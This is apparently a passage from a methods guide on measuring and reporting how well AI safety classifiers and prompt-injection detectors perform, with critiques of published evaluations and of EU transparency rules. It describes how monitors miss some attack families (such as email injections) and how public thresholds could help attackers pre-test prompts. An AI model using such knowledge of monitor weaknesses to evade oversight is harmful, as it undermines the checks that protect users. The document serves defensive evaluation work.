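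Mishra and colleagues used this method to compare detectors with a language model's own refusals, counting each refusal as a prediction that the prompt was harmful. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. Latent Guard, one of the detectors, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. With its FPR matched to each model's refusal FPR, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts using activations from the end of the user's instruction, and 44% using activations from just before the reply.

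They also split the difference in TPR into attacks gained and attacks lost. Let R be the share of attacks the model refuses, *a* the share of the answered attacks that the detector catches, and *b* the share of the refused attacks that it catches. The detector's gain over the refusals is

(1 − R) × *a* − R × (1 − *b*).

For Latent Guard read just before the reply, R was 0.32, *a* was 0.18 and *b* was 0.94. The detector gained 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, and lost 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2. The difference is about 10 points, but the median gain over the 15 models was 7.4, because medians do not combine exactly. The split helps an operator who plans to run both safeguards, since *a* measures what the detector adds to the refusals.

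The result also depends on how the evaluator reads the verdicts. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 harmful prompts that counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases, so part of the detector's gain comes from a crude definition of refusal.

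The winner changed when the benign prompts used for matching changed. The benign test prompts included 300 harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping and 236 ordinary instructions with one or two violent or criminal-sounding words added. The table compares the refusals with a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class and applied at the end of the instruction.

| Benign prompts used for matching | Probe's TPR minus the refusals' TPR (median) |
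| --- | --- |
| All 536 | −2.0 points |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping only | −7.9 points |
| Alarming words only | +47.1 points |

At the threshold from the last row, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 4% for the refusals. Its large gain therefore came with false alarms on benign prompts that the matching left out.

Matching works poorly when the verdicts produce very few false alarms or very many. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic sequences, compared a scored filter with language models' verdicts on records that included 362 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged nothing, so there was no operating point to match. Claude Opus 4.8 had five false alarms under one reading of its answers, so about five records determined the filter's threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 had 136 under another reading, enough for a stable threshold. But almost any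 good ranking catches nearly every hazard at that FPR (37.6%), so the comparison provided little information about how good the filter was.

### Average-F1 league tables

Many public comparisons rank moderators by F1 instead of by TPR at a matched FPR. If π is the share of attacks in the test set, then

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × TPR + π + (1 − π) × FPR).

F1 changes with the make-up of the test set even if the moderator's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose a cautious moderator has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, and an aggressive one has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 8%.

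| Share of attacks | F1, cautious | F1, aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 7% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 44% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, uses three datasets, ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest. Its headline figure is each model's average F1 across the three, weighted equally. XSTest therefore gets a third of the weight, although it has 450 of the 7,232 prompts, or 6%. ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts, gets the same weight with 70% of the prompts.

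Artificial Analysis produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and the ranking includes several of NVIDIA's own guard models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes one of them. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts it used.

The evaluation converted every model's answer into a safe or unsafe verdict, so each model was tested at its built-in operating point. A higher average F1 could mean that a model ranks prompts better or just that its threshold suits these three datasets. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by also reporting the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed. It says no single guardrail is best for every product.

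The instructions given to each model are another source of uncertainty. NVIDIA's models ran with NVIDIA's own templates, while Artificial Analysis wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which are designed to take a policy from the user. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories its developer advertises. Fomin's four judge prompts show how far wording can move an operating point, although these guards may be less sensitive to wording than a general-purpose model.

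Tuning a moderator's threshold separately for each dataset can further inflate its scores in a league table. In the earlier pooling example, attacks scored 0.4 and benign prompts 0.1 in one set, while attacks scored 0.9 and benign prompts 0.6 in the other. Separate thresholds give an F1 of 1.0 on both sets. If each set is half attacks, the best single threshold is 0.4, which gives 1.0 on one set and 0.67 on the other, for an average of 0.83. For Fomin's probe, tuning on BIPIA alone would add 17 points of F1 over the default threshold. Readers therefore need to know which threshold produced each score. *Nemotron Content Safety*, a documentation page for one of NVIDIA's guards, lists the threshold next to each result.

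### The Gate AI evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa designed their evaluation of the detector Gate AI to rule out tuning it separately for each dataset. Both work for the company that sells Gate AI, as Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) shows.

They pooled their 16 public datasets, split the prompts into five parts, and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. They report results at a threshold of 0.5 as well as at the single threshold described earlier.

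| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best F1 with FPR ≤ 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the threshold with four times as many false alarms because about 73% of the test prompts are attacks. That share is implied by the paper's F1 of 84.4% for flagging everything. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.16 for the stricter threshold and 0.05 for the looser one.

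Using a single threshold is better than tuning one for each dataset, but the headline result is still optimistic because every dataset contributed prompts to both training and testing. When the researchers left out whole datasets, F1 fell to 94.6%, according to Constellation Network, doubling the shortfall from a perfect score. In one section, the researchers say they chose the threshold using the held-out scores, which also produced the reported results. In another, they say they used separate validation data. If they used the held-out scores, their choice of threshold guaranteed the 1.0% FPR. The FPR was higher, at 2.7%, on the hard-benign set NotInject.

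To compare Gate AI with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa went back to one threshold per dataset, set to match each competitor's published FPR on that dataset where one existed. Matching FPRs is the right principle, but they chose each threshold on the same prompts they then used to score Gate AI, which they acknowledge inflates the result slightly. On BIPIA, Gate AI's F1 was 80.2% at the single threshold, below the best competitor's 88.0%. Changing only the threshold, to match an FPR of 0%, raised Gate AI's F1 to 91.9%, above that competitor's.

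The paper's main table also omits some matched results. Except in comparisons with Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, it includes a matched result only if resetting the threshold raised Gate AI's score, so readers cannot see where matching lowered it.

The competitors' figures come from earlier publications, which sometimes used different versions or subsets of the data. A paired interval can't be computed without decisions on individual prompts. Goehausen and Sousa instead drew random subsets of their own results, each as large as the competitor's test. For the dataset ilion-bench, they drew 380 of 400 prompts, so the subsets were almost identical and the interval for Gate AI's F1 was only 0.837 to 0.854. If F1 varied like a simple proportion, an ordinary 95% interval for 380 prompts would be about four times as wide and would include Lakera Guard's 0.809, which the published interval excludes.

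Only two of the seven benchmarks in Constellation Network's comparison of Gate AI with Lakera Guard are truly matched on FPR, according to the paper's footnotes, though the paper presents all seven as matched. Two others contain only benign prompts, so there is no TPR to compare. For the remaining three, Lakera's FPR was unknown and the researchers assumed it was 1%. One true match, on ilion-bench, is at an FPR of 29.5%, far above any budget discussed here. The other is on deepset at an FPR of 0.7%, where Gate AI's F1 was 88.7% and Lakera Guard's was 82.3%.

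## Reporting a moderator's performance

A careful evaluation can still mislead if the report omits a condition the results depend on. A TPR of 90% means little without the FPR at the same threshold, and neither rate means much unless the reader knows which prompts the evaluator used.

### What to include

Each item below prevents a specific mistake.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- |
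| Moderator version, input template and score formula | Comparing two different scores under one name |
| Policy, labelling rules and number of labellers | Treating a difference in definitions as an error |
| Source and size of each attack and benign set, and overlap with training data | Crediting the moderator for easy or memorised prompts |
| How the evaluator set the threshold, and on which prompts | Missing that someone tuned it on the test data |
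| Realised FPR on each benign population | Assuming that the target rate holds for all users |
| TPR and AUROC for each attack family, with intervals | Letting a large, easy family hide a small, hard one |
| The worst family, by name | Reading an average as a minimum |
| Results at two or more false-positive budgets | Relying on a lead that disappears at another budget |
| Results on changed attacks at the same threshold | Assuming that detection of known attacks carries over |
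| Unit of alarm | Reading a rate per message as a rate per conversation |
| Test date and conditions for retesting | Using old results after the model, users or attacks have changed |

The reported version should cover more than the model's weights. Tehabsim and colleagues treat the threshold-setting prompts and any reference prompts as part of a detector's security configuration, so the detector must be retested if either is replaced. For detectors that use reference prompts, they also recommend reporting results over several random draws of those prompts.

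Some services chain moderators together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content in areas such as biology for a larger reasoning model to review. A report on such a system should give the rates for the whole chain. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second flags 80% of those, the system catches 76% of attacks.

The conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. Gao distinguishes three claims about a probe. The weakest is that the model's activations contain information about the target, which requires only good ranking on held-out data. The next is that the probe adds something to a competitive monitor that reads the visible text at the same moment. The strongest is that the probe works as an alarm, which also requires a threshold fixed in advance, an acceptable realised false-alarm rate, enough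 positive cases and a stated penalty for alarms. None of Gao's four tests supported the strongest claim.

### A specimen report

Example Guard 2.1 and all the figures for it are invented. The moderator screens prompts and incoming emails for a fictional office assistant.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Score | Probability of the label "attack" from a fine-tuned encoder |
| Labels | An attack tries to override the assistant's instructions or obtain forbidden content; majority vote of three labellers |
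| Sources | Attacks: public collections, one prompt per request. Benign: the assistant's own logs, and a public hard-benign set |
| Training overlap | No exact or near-duplicate prompts found |
| Threshold-setting set | 5,000 other benign prompts from the assistant's users |
| Thresholds | 0.62 for a 1% budget and 0.91 for a 0.1% budget, each with 95% confidence; the same for prompts and emails |
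| Unit of alarm | One prompt or one email |
| Test date | October 2026 |
| Retest | After any change to the moderator or its sources of text, if the weekly flag rate doubles or halves, and at least every six months |

The results table gives TPR for the attack sets and FPR for the benign sets, with 95% intervals in brackets. AUROC compares the email injections with ordinary emails, and the other attacks with user prompts.

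| Test set | Number | AUROC | Flagged, 1% budget | Flagged, 0.1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks: role-play | 2,000 | 0.995 (0.993–0.997) | 97% (96–98%) | 80% (78–82%) |
| Attacks: role-play, newer prompts | 300 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 71% (66–76%) | 40% (35–46%) |
| Attacks: suffix | 400 | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 62% (57–67%) | 25% (21–29%) |
| Attacks: email injections (worst family) | 200 | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 18% (13–24%) | 3% (1–6%) |
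| Benign: user prompts | 5,000 | | 0.82% (0.6–1.1%) | 0.06% (0.02–0.18%) |
| Benign: ordinary emails | 2,000 | | 3.2% (2.5–4.1%) | 0.4% (0.2–0.8%) |
| Benign: hard-benign prompts | 500 | | 18% (15–22%) | 6% (4–8%) |

There are three attack families. The newer role-play prompts appeared after the moderator was trained and test how well it handles a changed version of the first family.

These results justify a short summary:

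> With its threshold set to allow at most 1% false positives, Example Guard 2.1 flagged 0.8% of ordinary user prompts. It caught 97% of known role-play attacks, 71% of newer ones and 62% of suffix attacks. It also flagged 18% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It is unsuitable for screening email, where it caught 18% of injections and flagged 3.2% of ordinary messages.

A marketing department could write a very different summary from the same table:

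> Example Guard 2.1 achieves an average AUROC of 0.98 on 2,600 attacks. It detects up to 97% of attacks, with a false-positive rate as low as 0.06%.

Every number in the second summary is correct, but the last two come from different thresholds. At the threshold with an FPR of 0.06%, the moderator catches 80% of the known role-play attacks and 66% of all 2,600 attacks. "Up to 97%" applies only to the attack family the moderator catches most often. The average AUROC is high because role-play prompts make up 77% of the attacks, and giving each family equal weight would lower it to 0.93. The summary also takes its FPR from user prompts alone. An operator who bought the moderator to protect an email assistant would learn nothing from the summary about the injections it misses or the emails it blocks.

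### What developers disclose

Published documents for six moderators vary widely in what they report. Two are Meta model cards, *Llama-Guard-4-12B* and *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. The other four are reports or papers: Google's *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024), the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The table lists the main results from each.

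| Moderator | AUROC | TPR at a fixed FPR | Threshold | False positives on live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | No | No, but one pair of TPR and FPR per input type | No | No |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Yes | Yes, at 1% | No | No |
| ShieldGemma | No, precision-recall area instead | No | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | No | No | Two named modes | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No | No | No | No |
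| Constitutional Classifiers++ | No | No, but attack success at a fixed flag rate | Target flag rate only | Share of queries flagged |

Prompt Guard 2's model card comes closest to the recommended format, and its figures show why AUROC should not be reported alone. On English prompts, the first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, whereas the normal model described earlier would predict 79%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has an AUROC only about 0.01 higher, at 0.998, but catches 97.5% of attacks at that rate.

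The benchmark behind these figures is private, and the card doesn't give its size or any confidence intervals. Biswas tested the same model at the same FPR on a set of direct injections and measured a TPR of 46.8%. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, because Meta counts a prompt as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The card also omits the detection rate at 1% FPR for languages other than English, which would be useful because the smaller model's AUROC is only 0.942 on the multilingual test.

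For Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a single operating point for each type of input, measured on a language model's responses. On English text, TPR is 69%, four points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and FPR is 11%, three points lower, so both improved. On other languages, TPR fell by two points and FPR by one. A slightly higher threshold could have caused both changes by itself, but readers can't check this without AUROC or a second operating point. The English figures are also unweighted averages over 13 hazard categories, and the model card doesn't show which category is worst.

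The Qwen3Guard results depend on a choice made separately for each benchmark. The model labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode a controversial text counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. For each benchmark, the Qwen Team counts the mode with the higher F1 towards the average, and says so beneath the table. These are the average F1 scores on seven English prompt benchmarks, with the two single-mode averages calculated from the published scores:

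| Moderator | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each benchmark | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode throughout | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode throughout | 86.2 |

Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by three points when it can switch modes and trails slightly when it can't. Switching is partly justified because the benchmarks define harm differently and an operator could pick the mode that suits its policy. But PolyGuard couldn't switch modes, so the table doesn't compare the two models on equal terms.

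A similar problem affects ShieldGemma's comparison with WildGuard. The ShieldGemma Team reports its own models' F1 at the best threshold, while WildGuard, which gives only verdicts, has no threshold to tune. Some of ShieldGemma's lead may therefore come from tuning. The paper is more thorough about its data. It gives the score formula, the number of test examples for each type of harm and the labelling method, a majority vote of three raters. (The later ShieldGemma 2, which Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) describe in *ShieldGemma 2*, moderates images.)

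OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, which is compatible with much higher accuracy on each policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score about 47%. Readers can use the figure to rank models on this test, but they can't convert it into a TPR or an FPR.

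Independent measurements help only if they include the same details. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* has a table of results for Prompt Guard 2, with columns for dataset revision, threshold and contamination. It reports an FPR of 3.2% on the hard-benign set NotInject, while Biswas measured 19.2% for the larger model and 13.0% for the smaller one at thresholds much lower than the default. The page doesn't give the number of prompts. Biswas's version of NotInject had 339, and no whole number of false alarms out of 339 gives the page's exact rate of 0.0315789, so the page's figure probably comes from a different version or only part of the set.

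### False positives in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the production version, a probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

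The 0.05% is a flag rate, not an FPR, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. At most 500 in every million queries were both harmless and flagged, so if attacks are rare, the FPR is at most about 0.05%. Finding the actual FPR would require people to label a sample of the flagged queries.

An average FPR over all traffic can also hide a high FPR for a small group. The researchers found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, but they did not report a separate FPR for those requests in their main results. Chemists and biologists are the users this system is most likely to block by mistake, so a separate FPR for them would be more informative than a more precise average.

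The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% an earlier study reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but its own comparison of four systems shows a smaller improvement.

| System | Serious attacks found / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 / 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
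| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 / 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last-generation system flagged 0.073%, so the production version reduced the flag rate by about a third. The two systems in between flagged even less. The production version's clearest advantage over them is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the two-stage cascade uses.

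The table reports the number of serious attacks that paid testers found instead of TPR. An attack counted if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain. For one discovery in 198,000 attempts, a 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the last-generation rate of 0.019. The comparison is also rough because the protected model, the questions and the testers' rewards changed between some of the systems.

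Counts like these depend on who does the testing. The paid testers found no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question past the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A report of "no universal jailbreak found" should therefore include who searched, for how long and with what tools.

The paper also reports a measure closer to TPR at a fixed FPR. The researchers set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With the best probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. An attack also failed if the language model refused or gave a harmless answer, so this result doesn't imply a TPR of 98.6%.

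### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers of "intermediary services", such as hosting services and online platforms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the public report must describe any automated moderation tools, their purposes and any safeguards, and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of those tools. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The article doesn't mention chatbots, so whether it covers an AI service depends on how the law classifies that service.

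The article does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that the literal meaning, the share of correct decisions, is unsuitable when one class is rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a moderator that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. They also pointed out that the law does not specify a test set or who decides the correct labels.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses part of this criticism. Under its reporting template, providers report accuracy, precision and recall (TPR) for each classifier and must explain how they calculated them. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. The template mentions FPR only as an example of a further indicator. For most providers, the first full year under the template is 2026, and reports are due by the end of February 2027.

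Precision and recall do not determine the FPR by themselves. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, with π now the share of harmful items, gives

FPR = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision.

With a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%, the FPR is 0.09% if 1% of items are harmful and 1.0% if 10% are. The accuracy figure can supply the missing share, because

π = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

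Accuracy is 99.7% in the first case and 97.1% in the second. A reader can therefore work out the FPR from the three required figures, but only if the provider measured all three on the same sample, which the template does not require, and didn't round them too heavily.

The template asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but a provider that examines only removed content can calculate precision and not recall. Recall also depends on the harmful items that the classifier left up, so someone has to search for those in a sample of the remaining content. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, an article from the DSA Observatory, similarly argues that counts of automated actions, however detailed, cannot reveal errors unless people judge whether the actions were right.

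The law also doesn't require much of what the specimen report contains. Neither Article 15 nor the template sets a maximum error rate or requires AUROC, results at a second threshold, or results by attack family, so a provider could comply fully without revealing that its classifier misses nearly every attack of one kind.

### What to keep from the public

Some details in a full report could help attackers. An attacker who can calculate a moderator's scores, as anyone can when the model's weights are public, could use an operator's exact threshold to check in advance whether the moderator will block a prompt. A list of missed prompts is even more dangerous because it gives attackers prompts that work.

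Ordinary readers lose little if the exact threshold stays private, because a value of 0.62 is meaningful only for one version of one moderator. They need to know the false-positive budget, the prompts used to set the threshold and the resulting rates. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, describe their thresholds in terms of the flag rate on WildChat. The public version of the specimen report could likewise omit 0.62 and 0.91.

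It is harder to decide whether to publish detection rates by family. Publishing that Example Guard catches only 18% of email injections shows attackers which attacks are likely to work. But attackers can learn this by testing the moderator themselves, while a customer who doesn't know it may connect the moderator to an inbox and rely on it. A developer could warn customers privately, then publish the figure once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period if it hasn't. Withholding the figure indefinitely would give new customers the same false confidence as the misleading summary.

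Auditors bound by confidentiality can receive much more. With each test prompt's score, label, family and request number, plus the thresholds, they can recalculate every rate, AUROC and interval without seeing any prompt. Gao checked the published results similarly, by recomputing them from stored predictions. Recalculating catches arithmetic errors but not mislabelled prompts, near-duplicates or overlap with the training data. To find those, auditors have to read the prompts, which they could do on the developer's computers. They should also test the moderator on their own prompts, which the developer has never seen.

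A developer can also show that nobody changed the test after seeing the results. Before testing, it puts the prompts, labels and thresholds in one file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The public learns nothing about the contents, but an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original.

The Digital Services Act has its own audit requirement in Article 37. Zornetta (2026) considers it one of the law's most significant innovations because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose, and critics have dismissed many transparency reports as public relations. To verify a classifier's published recall, an auditor would need access to the sample behind it, including the content the classifier left up.
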